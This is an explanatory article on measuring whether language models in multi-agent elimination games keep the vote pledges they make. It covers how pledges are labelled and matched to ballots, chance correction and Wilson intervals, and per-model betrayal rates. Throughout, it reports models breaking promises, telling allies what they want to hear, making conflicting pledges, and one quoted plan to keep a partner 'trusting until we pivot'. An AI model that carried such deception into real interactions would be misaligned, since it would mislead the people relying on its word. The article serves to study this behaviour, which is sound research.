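# Do language models vote as they promised? Private pledges and actual ballots in elimination games

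## What is an elimination game, and why do players pledge votes?

In an elimination game, players talk and vote one player out each round until few remain. In many versions, the eliminated players then choose the winner from the finalists. The television show *Survivor* is the best-known example. Researchers now run games in which every player is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. The models often promise votes in their messages to one another, and a few steps later each model has to cast a vote.

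A vote pledge is easier to check than most statements a language model makes about what it will do. The model must vote in the same round, it chooses from a short list of names, and the game software records its choice. Finding a mismatch mostly means comparing two lines in a log. Interpreting the mismatch is harder, and much of the difficulty comes from how the games work.

### One round of the game

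Suppose seven models, labelled P1 to P7, play an elimination game. Each player writes a short statement that everyone reads, then the players pair off to exchange private messages. Next, each player casts a ballot naming one other player for removal, without seeing anyone else's ballot. The software removes the player with the most votes. If two players tie, some versions hold another vote and others draw lots. The remaining six players then start the next round.

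The order of the steps varies between games, and it matters for promises. *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur), an eight-model tournament on GitHub, puts private messages last, so a promise may be the last thing a player reads before it votes. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) opens the round with private talks and follows them with public speeches, so every player can still read something that changes its choice. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes two elimination games in a larger collection of social games, and there the evidence comes from open discussion.

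Once two players remain, each makes a last speech, and the eliminated players, who form the jury, vote for the winner. A finalist may therefore need the votes of players it helped to remove. Murphy points out that aggressive play can get a player through the early rounds but then make it lose the final. Some versions have no jury. In Dead Last, one of the two games He and colleagues run, the last three players share 100 points only if all three propose the same split.

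### What a player reads

A language model keeps no memory between steps of the game, so each time a player has to speak or vote, the software sends a new prompt and receives one reply. In the template that He and colleagues print, the prompt contains the player's name, the rules, the player's goal, any secret information, the log of everything that player may see, and the actions currently available. In games with private messages, the log differs for each player. P1's prompt contains the public history and P1's own chats, but not what P2 wrote to P3. At the end of each round, Murphy adds a step in which every player updates a memory of the game so far.

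A promise, and any plan behind it, reaches the voting step only as text. Suppose P1 promised P2 protection while planning, in reasoning the other players couldn't see, to turn on P2 in the next round. By the next round that reasoning is gone, unless the software carries it forward or the model works it out again from the same log. Anyone describing what a model intended all along has to take this into account.

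### Why players need each other's votes

With seven ballots, a single vote against P4 can at best put P4 into a tie, and only if the other six votes all go to different players. Two votes are enough to remove P4 if the other five go to five different players, and four are enough however the rest vote. Players therefore depend on others to vote with them against a target and not to vote against them. In Dead Last, He and colleagues require more than half of the votes for a removal, which means four votes in a game of six players.

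The same team tested how much of this coordination depends on discussion by replaying 90 games of their *Survivor* version without the discussion phase. The share of ballots naming the player eliminated that round fell from 78% to 62%, losing most of its margin over the 55% expected from random voting. That baseline is high because the eliminated player is by definition the one with the most votes.

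Cutting the discussion turn in that experiment also removes a model's chance to reason in writing before it votes, so the effects of talking and reasoning are not separated. In Werewolves, a game in which a secret minority hides among the players, He and colleagues did separate them by replacing discussion with a private reasoning turn, which recovered little of the effect of discussion. I would be surprised if *Survivor* behaved very differently, but they ran this check only on Werewolves.

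### Why a pledge is fragile

The rules don't make players keep their promises. A promise to vote a certain way is what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as costless, nonbinding and unverifiable by the listener. With a secret ballot, the listener may be unable to check the promise even after the vote, although votes sometimes become known. In a game log that Murphy prints, one player admits to another that it voted against it in the previous round. In the logs that lechmazur quotes, a model reproaches an ally for a particular vote, which it had either inferred or read in the game history. In games that end with a jury, only one player can win, so an alliance that survives to the final has to end there. In Dead Last, the last three players can share the points, but the first removal needs four players, so they cannot all be among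 the last three.

Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, offer two tests for a statement about what the speaker plans to do. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. In their easy case, two colleagues want to eat together, and one tells the other which restaurant she is heading for. She has no reason to mislead him, and once he believes her, she wants to go there.

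Their hard case is the prisoner's dilemma, which they present as two people choosing how hard to work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other 5. A promise to work hard fails both tests. The speaker wants her partner to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she gets more by slacking whatever her partner does.

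Voting promises fall between the restaurant and the dilemma. If eliminating P4 is the best outcome for both P1 and P2, P1's announcement that it will vote for P4 is close to the restaurant case. A promise by P1 not to vote for P2 is less reliable. P1 benefits if P2 believes the promise, whether or not it is true, because P2 then has less reason to vote against P1. Whether P1 has a reason to keep the promise depends on how useful P2 still is to it.

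Players have more reason to keep a pledge when they interact repeatedly. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms that each agree to restrict output for as long as the other does. If the firms care enough about later profits, the threat of a return to full competition gives each a reason to comply. A no-vote pact that two players renew every round works in much the same way, since a player who breaks it can expect a vote in return if the other survives. The firms' offer to restrict output still fails the self-signaling test, because each firm would want its rival to comply even if it planned to cheat. Farrell and Rabin suspect that such talk does some good anyway.

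Reputation depends on a longer record of behaviour. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Because only actions can show reliability, the other agent benefits from behaving reliably for a time, and the theory also describes when it benefits from exploiting that reputation. Language-model players campaign on their records. In Murphy's sample game, one player bases its third-round speech on the claim that it has honoured every commitment so far. With a jury, such a record still matters after the last elimination, because players who were betrayed get a vote at the end.

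Farrell studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk could partly coordinate them, but never completely once their interests conflicted even slightly. Players' interests conflict much more in an elimination game. Theory also always permits an outcome in which listeners ignore every message and speakers, knowing this, write anything at all. Language models did not play this way in the two elimination games that He and colleagues ran. After one player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with the 24% expected by chance.

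Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. The only way to find out whether language models do the same is to count how often their votes match their pledges.

### Three kinds of pledge

A pledge is a statement by a player that commits it to a future vote. The example lines here are inventions.

A protection pledge commits the speaker not to vote against a named player, as in "P2, my vote stays off you tonight." A target pledge commits the speaker to vote against a named player, as in "I'm putting P5's name down this round." A conditional pledge states an exception or trigger, as in "You're safe with me unless you dodge P3's question in your speech."

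These pledges restrict the speaker's vote to very different degrees. A protection pledge rules out one name, while a target pledge rules out all but one. A conditional pledge can leave the vote almost unrestricted. In Murphy's sample game, two players renew a no-vote pact with exceptions for evasion and "chaos", and it is hard to think of a vote that a player could not defend under those terms.

### Four explanations of a broken pledge

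Suppose P1 writes to P2, "my vote stays off you tonight", and then votes to eliminate P2. At least four different sequences of events could have produced those two log entries.

P1 may have lied when it made the pledge, already meaning to vote for P2. lechmazur quotes a log line in which the model DeepSeek R1 comes close to announcing a deception, telling a partner to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot".

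P1 may instead have meant the pledge and then changed its mind, perhaps because of something P2 said afterwards. In another quoted line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes that P8 has been its closest ally throughout the game, but that it must now break the alliance because P8 would be too strong in the final rounds. This reads like a change of mind, though a model that had planned the break from the start could have written the same sentence.

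P1 may also have lost track of which player it had promised to spare. Language models can make such mistakes about the state of the game. In the quoted logs, players propose targeting someone who has already been eliminated, and one player introduces itself under another player's label. If a player pledges to vote against someone who is no longer in the game, its ballot cannot match the pledge.

P1 may also have made promises that it could not keep together. Every ballot must name someone, so with three players left, a player that has promised safety to both of the others must break one promise, however sincere it was. In Murphy's sample game, one player acknowledges no-vote pacts with several others but calls them guardrails and denies that they form a voting bloc. Another lists its obligations before voting and cannot tell whether an understanding from the previous round still applies.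 Making conflicting pledges becomes closer to lying when the player could see, as it made the second promise, that it would have to break one of them.

lechmazur picked the quoted lines because they were entertaining, so they give no idea of how common any of this is.

### Counting pledges

Three quantities measure how well models keep their word. The first is how often a model makes pledges, since a model that rarely pledges has few pledges to break. The second is the kept rate, the share of checkable pledges that the speaker honours on its next ballot. The third is the say–do gap, the remaining share, which the speaker breaks.

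The last is the chance rate, the kept rate that a player voting at random would reach. With *n* players left, a random voter chooses among *n* − 1 others, so it spares a named ally with probability (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) and hits a named target with probability 1/(*n* − 1). These probabilities are 83% and 17% with seven players left, and both are 50% with three left. Across all the pledges that He and colleagues checked, the chance rates were 73% for sparing an ally and 25% for hitting a target. In those games, keeping three quarters of pledges would be barely better than chance for protection pledges but three times the chance rate for target pledges.

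## How is a private pledge matched to the ballot that follows?

To match a private pledge to a vote, a researcher needs the players' messages, their ballots, and the order of both. Murphy's game, Agent Island, provides all three. The software draws seven players at random from a pool of models and gives them four-letter labels such as XTFR. At the start of each of the five elimination rounds, the surviving players take turns picking another player for a private exchange, called a sidebar. A player picked by several others holds several sidebars. Each player then gives a public speech and casts a secret vote with a written rationale. If players tie for the most votes, the software removes one of them at random, so nobody votes twice in a round.

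A full game has rounds of seven, six, five, four and three players, which makes 25 sidebars and 25 elimination ballots. Murphy released the logs of 999 games among 49 models, so there are close to 25,000 of each, less any ballots that the software failed to read. Each log contains the sidebars, speeches, vote rationales and eliminations. It also identifies the model behind each label and includes the model's reasoning where the provider exposes it.

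Murphy used the logs to rank the models and to test whether jurors favour finalists from their own company, but did not calculate how often models kept their pledges. Nobody appears to have published that rate from these logs since, so the method for calculating it has to come mostly from studies that matched words to actions in other settings.

### Finding the pledges

First, a labeller (a person, a program or a language model) reads each message and decides whether it commits the speaker to a future vote.

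Many private messages contain no pledge. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) sorts the private messages that language-model agents sent in a game where they decide how much to contribute and campaign to become manager. Claude sent 43.2 private messages per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), of which 19.6 offered a vote in exchange for a reward and 18.6 were social. GPT-4o sent 17.7, of which only 0.5 were such offers. Pooling pledges from two models like these would describe Claude almost entirely, so the share of pledges kept needs to be calculated separately for each model and reported with the number of pledges.

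A pledge can also span more than one message. In the first round of the game that Murphy prints, XTFR proposes that it and ZJLW not vote for each other, and ZJLW replies "pact locked". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studies Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once. It counts agreeing to another player's proposal as committing to the action directly, so ZJLW's reply would be a pledge. XTFR's message is slightly different, because its "how about" is only an offer until ZJLW accepts. A labeller that reads each message in isolation could miss both players' pledges.

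Whoever labels a message, whether a person or a model, should not have information about how the speaker voted. Someone who knows that P1 voted against P2 may read a friendly but vague sentence as a promise and count it as broken. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, avoided this in a game where one of four agents knows which room is deadly. Three language models labelled the content of each message without information about roles, timing or outcome, and fixed rules then combined the labels with the record of what the agents did. All three models' labels gave the informed agent the same classification in 346 of 392 runs. Three people classified 24 of the runs by hand and agreed with the final category 85% of the time on average.

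Checks on the labeller should also cover messages in which it found no pledge. He and colleagues confirmed 34 of 40 labels, but they checked only flagged messages, which can reveal false alarms but not missed pledges. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents make to users, checked 300 replies by hand, half from those the software had flagged and half from the rest.

People find this kind of reading difficult too. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), annotators labelled human players' messages from Diplomacy, but their labels for whether a message discussed game moves were too unreliable to use. After the researchers simplified the instructions and trained expert annotators, the estimated accuracy of the new labels was still only 0.65 to 0.74. Labellers should do better with vote pledges, which are more explicit than most talk about Diplomacy moves, but these results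 are a reason not to rely on any one labeller.

### From a pledge to a verdict

For each pledge, the researcher records the speaker, the recipient, the named player, the round, the exact words and any exceptions. The recipient and the named player are often different. If P1 tells P2 "I'm voting P5", P2 is the recipient and P5 is the named player. A separate entry may show P1 promising P5 safety in the same round. A mutual pact gets two entries, because one partner can keep it while the other breaks it. Repeats of the same pledge to the same player in the same round should count once, or the most repetitive players will dominate the total.

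It also matters whether the recipient saw the pledge before the vote. Agents in Four Bridges talk in real time, and some of their messages arrive late or are cut off. Casey and colleagues therefore classified behaviour twice, once from what an agent wrote and once from what the others received. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 cases. Agent Island runs in turns, which removes most of this problem, but players give public speeches between the sidebars and the vote. A player can use its speech to withdraw a private promise, so the record needs to include any withdrawals.

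The researcher then finds the speaker's next ballot. A protection pledge is kept if the ballot names anyone other than the protected player, and a target pledge is kept only if the ballot names the target. A pledge can't be checked if the ballot is unreadable, the named player has already left the game, or the pledge names nobody, as with a promise to vote for whoever gives the weakest speech.

Other studies use similar rules. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) checks promises between language models playing Diplomacy against the next set of orders, and counts indirect violations and failures to act as broken promises. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses a simulated market where language models email one another, and counts only promised transfers of money or products that can be checked against the simulator's records. The researchers fixed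 the time allowed for each transfer in advance, so they could not wait until a promise happened to come true.

For votes, the next-ballot rule has the same advantage, but it works badly for standing agreements. FDDZ and QSZX, two other players in Murphy's printed game, made a no-vote pact in round 1 and still treated it as binding in round 3. The next-ballot rule gives that pact two checks, one for each partner, while checking it every round until one of them leaves gives six. A player that forms one alliance and honours it for a long time looks much better under the every-round rule, so the researcher should choose a rule before counting.

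### How far judges agree

Deciding whether a vote fits a loosely worded commitment takes judgement, unlike comparing the name in a pledge with the name on a ballot. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) similarly used GPT-5 to judge whether speakers' comments in simulated school boards, councils and courts matched their later votes. They compared its judgements with human answers on 50 examples. Three crowdworkers saw each recorded vote with up to three earlier turns by the same speaker, and answered whether the two were consistent.

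After Merrill and Srivastava dropped the answers marked "unclear", GPT-5 matched individual workers' answers at a rate of 0.728 and the workers' majority answer at 0.714. These were the lowest rates in their four tasks. The rates were 0.893 and 0.900 for judging whether an excerpt contained a vote at all. The lowest-scoring task was also the only one in which using the majority answer did not raise the match rate, so random slips by individual workers may not be the main problem, though the samples are too small to be sure.

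The 0.714 figure describes how well a model matches people, who may match one another more or less often than that. The task is also harder than checking "I won't vote for you" against a name. The result is more relevant to conditional pledges, where someone must decide whether a speech was evasive enough to release the speaker from its promise.

High agreement between labellers can also overstate how reliable their labels are. In the Diplomacy study, three labellers agreed 84% of the time on 50 messages, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, presumably because one answer was much more common than the other. All three labellers were also GPT-4o, run at different randomness settings, so they could easily have made the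 same mistakes.

### Coding a real game

Murphy prints one early sidebar from the sample game, the speeches and ballots of round 3, and the two finalists' closing speeches. The other sidebars are in the released log but not in the paper. A reader who has only the excerpts can code some pledges confidently but can only guess at others.

The round 1 pact between XTFR and ZJLW is the clearest case. The full exchange is available, the pact covers "this round", and the promise not to vote for each other has no exceptions. Both players later said they had voted for WGWF, the first player eliminated, so this counts as two kept protection pledges. They also agreed to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech, and their ballots did match, but this doesn't count as a target pledge because they named nobody.

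These two codings rely on players' own accounts of their votes, which can be wrong. In round 2, for example, six players voted and HQKM was eliminated. In round 3, FDDZ wrote that XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW had all voted against QSZX in the previous round. If they had, QSZX would have received at least three votes. HQKM could not vote for itself, so it would have received at most two, from FDDZ and QSZX. QSZX would then have been eliminated instead, so FDDZ must have been mistaken. ZJLW said it voted against HQKM, which fits the result. QSZX said it had received three votes, which means that HQKM also received three and lost the random draw. A coder who relied on FDDZ's account would have recorded ZJLW's vote incorrectly.

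In round 3, QSZX voted for XTFR and explained that it was sparing PXBB because "we established a mutual non-vote this round". PXBB voted for QSZX, which was eliminated with three votes against it. The printed ballots confirm both votes, but whether PXBB broke a pledge depends on a sidebar that Murphy does not print. PXBB's rationale mentions no agreement with QSZX. PXBB, which called its no-vote pacts guardrails, may have given QSZX a plain promise or one with exceptions, or QSZX may have read a promise into something vaguer. QSZX gave its account in a private vote rationale, where a false claim would have gained it nothing, so an honest mistake is more likely than an invention. Based on the excerpts, the best coding for the pledge is "broken, on the recipient's account".

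The round 4 vote is harder to match to a pledge. PXBB reports voting for FDDZ, who then left the game. The two had reached an understanding in round 2 not to vote for each other, but by round 3 FDDZ was already unsure whether it still applied, and PXBB later said that its dealings with FDDZ had always allowed for exceptions. Checking whether PXBB kept its pledge would require the sidebars from rounds 2 and 4.

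In round 5, with only XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW remaining, XTFR voted to eliminate ZJLW, its partner since the first sidebar. Their round-1 pact had expired by its own terms, and they had renewed it in round 3 with exceptions for evasion, contradiction and chaos. XTFR told the jury that it had always kept such an exception and had judged ZJLW's last speech "slightly less operational" than PXBB's, which is a much milder fault than evasion or chaos. If the pair renewed the pact in round 5 on the same terms, a strict coder would call it broken, while a lenient one would accept XTFR's excuse. If they did not renew it, there was no pledge to break.

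### Correcting for chance

Even when every pledge has a verdict, the share kept needs to be compared with the chance rate. With *n* players left, a player voting at random among the others would keep a protection pledge with probability (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1) and a target pledge with probability 1/(*n* − 1). With six players, these rates are 80% and 20%.

The chance-corrected rate puts both kinds of pledge on one scale:

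(kept − chance) / (1 − chance)

A corrected rate of zero means the player did no better than random voting, and one means it kept every pledge. If six players are left, a random voter would keep 80% of its protection pledges and 20% of its target pledges. A model that keeps 90% and 60% has a corrected rate of (0.90 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.5 for protection and (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.5 for targets. The two results are equally good on this scale, although the raw rates are 30 points apart, because the model breaks half as many pledges of each kind as a random voter would.

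The scale is less even below zero. In a six-player round, a player that broke every protection pledge would score −4, while one that broke every target pledge would score only −0.25. A few broken protection pledges can therefore outweigh many target pledges in a combined average, so reporting the two kinds separately is safer.

When pledges come from several rounds, each should be compared with the chance rate for its own round. The chance rate for protection pledges falls as players leave, so the raw share that are kept would decline over the game even if everyone voted at random. The 73% chance rate in He and colleagues' games is about what a mix of six-, five- and four-player rounds would produce.

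Random voting is a simple baseline, but players do not vote at random. In round 3 of Murphy's sample game, nobody voted for PXBB, so the players who had agreed to spare PXBB may have given up nothing. FDDZ's promise to QSZX was tested, because the other three players who could vote for QSZX all did. One way to capture this difference is to measure how often players vote against someone they made no promise to. A single round has too few such players, so this would take many games, but the released logs contain enough games to try it.

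### What goes into the denominator

The same ballots can yield very different kept rates, depending on which pledges the researcher counts. Round 3 of the sample game is a convenient test because all five ballots are published. The players' speeches and rationales describe five no-vote pacts: XTFR with ZJLW, XTFR with PXBB, FDDZ with QSZX, QSZX with PXBB, and FDDZ with PXBB. Taken at face value, these amount to ten protection pledges, one from each player in each pact. The players kept nine of them, and PXBB broke the other by voting against QSZX. With five players, a random vote would keep a given pledge 75% of the time.

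| Pledges counted in round 3 | Kept | Raw rate | Chance-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| Without the FDDZ–PXBB pact, which may have expired | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.50 |
| Only pacts that players made or renewed in round 3 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.33 |
| Only pacts from round 3 with no known exceptions | 1 of 2 | 50% | −1.00 |
| Only pacts that both partners clearly describe | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1.00 |

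Each of these rules is defensible, but their results range from perfect loyalty to something far worse than random voting. The differences would shrink with thousands of pledges but not disappear, because the rules select different kinds of pledge. For instance, requiring both partners to describe a pact removes the only broken pledge in the round. This rule probably makes traitors look more loyal in general, because a player that has just betrayed someone has little reason to mention the agreement.

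Conditional pledges cause much of the variation. The annotators in *Empty Commitments* label commitments that depend on the user's next message but set them aside when deciding the outcome. This is a reasonable main rule for elimination games, since it leaves only pledges that can be checked against the log. However, a model can avoid being counted by making every promise conditional, so researchers should report the number of pledges set aside next to the kept rate. They could also publish two extra rates, one that counts every vote against a partner who received a conditional pledge as a broken pledge and one that counts none of these votes as broken pledges. The true rate should lie between the two.

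Pledges can also conflict. Each ballot names one player, so a voter can keep at most one of two promises to vote against different players. If P1 tells P2 that it will vote against P4, and then tells P3 that it will vote against P5, it can keep at most 50% of its pledges if both count, but 100% if only the latest counts. Counting only the latest pledge makes sense if P1 changed its mind and told P2 so. If P1 told each ally what that ally wanted to hear, this rule hides the behaviour that the researcher is looking for.

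Promising protection to too many players has a similar effect. A player that promises safety to everyone must break exactly one promise, however it votes. Its kept rate is then (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1), the same as the chance rate, so its corrected rate is always zero. A corrected rate of zero can therefore come from ignoring promises when voting or from making too many, and researchers have to check the number of pledges per ballot to tell which.

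PXBB was close to this position in round 3. If all the reported pacts were in force, it had promised to spare three of the four other players and could keep its word only by voting for ZJLW. In its speech, ZJLW mentioned guardrails "like with XTFR/PXBB", which may mean that PXBB had a pact with ZJLW too. In that case, any vote by PXBB would have broken a promise.

For protection pledges, counting the ballots that broke no pledge always gives the same corrected rate as counting pledges, as long as both methods use all the pledges, because a ballot can never break more than one of them. In round 3, four of the five ballots (80%) broke no protection pledge. A random voter would have had a 25% chance of breaking none in PXBB's place and a 75% chance in the place of ZJLW, who had only one pledge to keep. Averaged over the five players, the chance rate is 50%, so the corrected rate is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50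 = 0.60, the same as for the ten pledges.

When a tie leads to a revote, the analyst must also choose which ballot to compare with the pledge. This does not arise in Agent Island. In the game that lechmazur runs, tied votes are followed by short statements and another vote. If the tie persists, it is settled by cumulative votes and then, if necessary, by a random draw. Suppose that six players remain and P1 has promised to spare P2. P1 votes for P3 on the first ballot, but P2 and P4 tie, and P1 votes for P2 on the second. P1 kept the pledge if only the first ballot counts, but broke it if only the last one does. The revote also changes the chance rate. A random voter spares P2 80% of the time on the first ballot, but only 50% of the time on the second if it is limited to the two tied players. If P1 had promised safety to both P2 and P4, such a revote would force it to break a promise that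 it had kept on the first ballot.

The first ballot is the better choice for the main rate because the players were discussing that vote when they made their promises. Revotes could have a separate rate with its own chance level. A promise made during the tie-break statements belongs with the revote.

### How uncertain the rate is

A kept rate of 90% means much less if it comes from ten pledges than from a thousand. The usual way to show this is a 95% confidence interval, and several of these studies use the version that Wilson published in 1927. If *p* is the share of pledges kept, *N* the number of pledges and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

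[*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

Wilson's interval contains the underlying rates that would not make the observed result too surprising. For nine kept pledges out of ten, it runs from 60% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula gives 71% to 109%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. Wilson's interval always stays between 0% and 100%, which is useful for pledges because kept rates are often close to 100%.

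Nine kept pledges out of ten would not be enough to show that players did better than random voting, because the interval runs from 60% to 98% and the five-player chance rate of 75% lies well inside it. With 90 kept pledges out of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%, which excludes chance. When He and colleagues judged votes in hidden-role games, they called a model reliably better than chance only if the whole interval lay above the chance rate. They add that failing this test does not prove that a model plays at chance.

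The market study shows the same effect with real promises. In emails that the researchers classed as misaligned, agents carried out 56.9% of 58 promised transfers (Wilson interval 44.1% to 68.8%). In neutral emails, they carried out 31.5% of 467 (27.4% to 35.8%). The first interval is about three times as wide, but the two do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is surprising that agents kept a larger share of the promises in misaligned emails.

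Wilson's formula assumes that pledges are independent, but pledges from the same game are not. When everyone votes against the same player, as often happens, most of the other protection pledges in that round are kept, while any promise to spare the target may be broken. The same models also speak several times in a game, and an early betrayal can affect every later round. This makes pledges from one game more alike than pledges from different games, so the formula gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

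If each game contributes *m* pledges and the outcomes of two pledges from the same game have correlation *r*, the variance of the kept rate is about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if all pledges were independent. The true correlation in Agent Island is unknown, but with 25 pledges per game and a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 3.4. A thousand pledges would then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the interval should be almost twice as wide.

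Within a single ballot, the dependence runs in the opposite direction. PXBB's vote in round 3 decided three pledges, and breaking one meant keeping the other two. The net effect on the interval is hard to guess, so it is better to measure it. The standard method is to treat the game as the unit. A researcher repeatedly samples 999 whole games at random, with replacement, and measures how much the kept rate varies across these samples. Murphy did the equivalent for the 3,601 juror-finalist pairs in the company loyalty analysis by computing standard errors that allow for dependence within each game.

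Rates for individual models will be much less certain than the overall rate. One model in Agent Island played a single game and so cast at most five elimination ballots, while the busiest played 289 games. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which studies repeated negotiation between language models, sets a minimum number of votes to deal with small samples. It measures how often an agent's votes contradict its public reasons and known priorities, and records 0.5 for insufficient evidence if the agent has cast fewer than three votes on other agents' proposals. Leaving the score blank would be safer, because an agent that contradicts itself in exactly half of its votes also scores 0.5, and nobody can tell the two apart once the scores are averaged.

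## How often do models vote against their word, and which models do it most?

The closest direct measurement comes from He and colleagues, who compared what ten language models said in two elimination games with how they voted next. Overall, the models voted against a declared ally about 8% of the time, compared with 27% for random voting. They failed to follow their own calls for a joint vote 17% of the time, compared with 75% for random voting. The models differed widely. GPT-5-mini voted against 2% of its declared allies, and Gemma3-4B voted against 21%.

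All of these figures come from open discussion. The nearest equivalent for private messages is the "buddy betrayal rate" in lechmazur's tournament. This rate counts votes against a private chat partner, whether or not the voter had promised anything.

### What counted as a pledge

The data come from 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. Ten models took part, with six different models in each game. Each model played 144 games, and together they gave 4,769 speeches. Three of the models are from OpenAI, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen family. The number at the end of a Gemma or Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

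The language model Qwen3.8-27B read each speech, along with the rules, the phase of the game and the list of players, and labelled alliance declarations and joint vote calls. In an alliance declaration, the speaker names another player as an ally, and keeps its word if its next vote is not against that player. In a joint vote call, the speaker urges the others to vote out a named player, and keeps its word if its own next vote is against that player.

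These statements resemble protection and target pledges, but not all of them are explicit promises. A player that announces "P2 and I are working together" has not said that it will spare P2 tonight. A player that says "let's all vote for P4" is asking the others to act, but it would be strange for that player to vote for someone else, so the call commits it too, though less firmly than "I'm voting for P4" would. The labeller also read each speech without the full conversation, so it could easily miss a short acceptance such as "agreed, I'm in".

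To check whether the results depended on the labeller, He and colleagues repeated the labelling with another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and with a program that matches fixed sentence patterns. The three labellers gave kept rates within 2 percentage points of each other and ranked the models in nearly the same order (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order). This is better evidence than agreement between three copies of one model, because a pattern matcher does not misread sentences the way a language model might.

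Qwen3.8-27B found some statements that the patterns missed. The team checked 40 labels by hand, all from this group, and confirmed 34. These were the harder cases, so the error rate across all labels is probably below 15%. Wrong labels would mostly make the models look less reliable than they are. If 15% of the calls were not really calls, and the votes after them matched only by chance, a true kept rate of 93% would appear as 83%.

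### Who could hear the speeches

He and colleagues never state who hears a speech in these two games, but other details leave little doubt that everyone does. Their software marks each message as public, team or private, and *Survivor* and Dead Last have no teams. In their published delivery procedure, a message that a player writes in a private phase goes back only to that player, and they describe targeted delivery only for messages from the game itself. A speech that other players could hear therefore had to be public. The researchers also measured how often other players followed a call, which makes sense only if those players had heard it.

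The results therefore provide no direct evidence about private pledges. A public pledge has more witnesses, so a player who breaks one can lose the trust of every other player. A player also can't publicly promise P2 a vote against P4 and P3 a vote against P5 without both of them hearing the two promises. Private messages remove these obstacles, which is a reason to expect models to break private pledges more often.

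Models might instead break public calls more often than private target pledges, because a public call warns its target, who can then campaign against it and give the caller a reason to back down. This effect is probably smaller than the first, but nobody seems to have measured both kinds of promise in the same models.

### The results for each model

The table shows how often each model made either kind of statement and how often it kept its word. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals for the share of allies spared.

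| Model | Speeches with a declaration or call | Declared allies spared | 95% interval | Own calls followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 98% of 322 | 96–99% | 92% of 319 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 83% of 23 | 63–93% | 86% of 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 90% of 21 | 71–97% | 81% of 170 |
| Gemma3-27B | 58% | 92% of 75 | 84–96% | 89% of 257 |
| Gemma3-12B | 42% | 91% of 74 | 82–95% | 88% of 170 |
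| Gemma3-4B | 44% | 79% of 34 | 63–90% | 59% of 137 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 91% of 80 | 83–96% | 88% of 106 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68% | 85% of 103 | 77–91% | 87% of 289 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50% | 83% of 46 | 69–91% | 62% of 175 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 83% of 18 | 61–94% | 82% of 182 |
| Random voting | – | 73% | – | 25% |

GPT-5-mini ranks highest in both columns and Gemma3-4B lowest. After correction for chance, GPT-5-mini scores (0.98 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73) = 0.93 for allies and (0.92 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.89 for calls, while Gemma3-4B scores 0.22 and 0.45. Gemma3-4B's raw rate is higher for allies (79%) than for calls (59%), but the correction reverses the order because a random voter would spare an ally 73% of the time and match its own call only 25% of the time. Gemma3-4B voted against its declared allies about four-fifths as often as a random voter would have.

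Even 0.22 may be too high, because the 73% chance rate is an average over all the models' declarations, and the chance rate in a six-player round is 80%. Gemma3-4B gave 381 speeches, the fewest of any model, while GPT-5-mini gave 527 in the same number of games, which suggests that Gemma3-4B tended to be eliminated early. If most of its declarations came from six-player rounds, its 79% is about what random voting would give.

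Qwen3-1.7B spared 15 of 18 declared allies, or 83%, with an interval of 61% to 94%. A random voter would have spared about 73%, or 13 of the 18, which is within that interval. The intervals for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B also include 73%, so half of the models show no reliable loyalty to their declared allies. GPT-4o-mini's 90% is weaker evidence of loyalty than Qwen3-4B's 85% because it rests on 21 declarations instead of 103. The true intervals are probably wider because pledges from the same game are linked.

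The ranking based on calls is firmer because each model has at least 93 checks. All ten models are far above chance, but Gemma3-4B (51% to 67%) and Qwen2.5-3B (55% to 69%) are clearly worse than the other eight. Together they made 16% of the calls and about 38% of the broken ones.

Which model looks worst also depends on whether one compares the rate of betrayals or their number. GPT-4o broke 17% of its alliance declarations and GPT-5-mini only 2%, but GPT-4o made so few that it voted against a declared ally about four times in 144 games, compared with about six times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also raises the combined result because it made 40% of all the declarations. The ten models together spared 92% of their declared allies, but without GPT-5-mini the figure is about 88%.

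### Larger and newer models

Within the Gemma family, the kept rates rise sharply between 4 and 12 billion parameters and then level off. Gemma3-4B followed 59% of its calls, Gemma3-12B 88% and Gemma3-27B 89%. They spared 79%, 91% and 92% of their allies, respectively.

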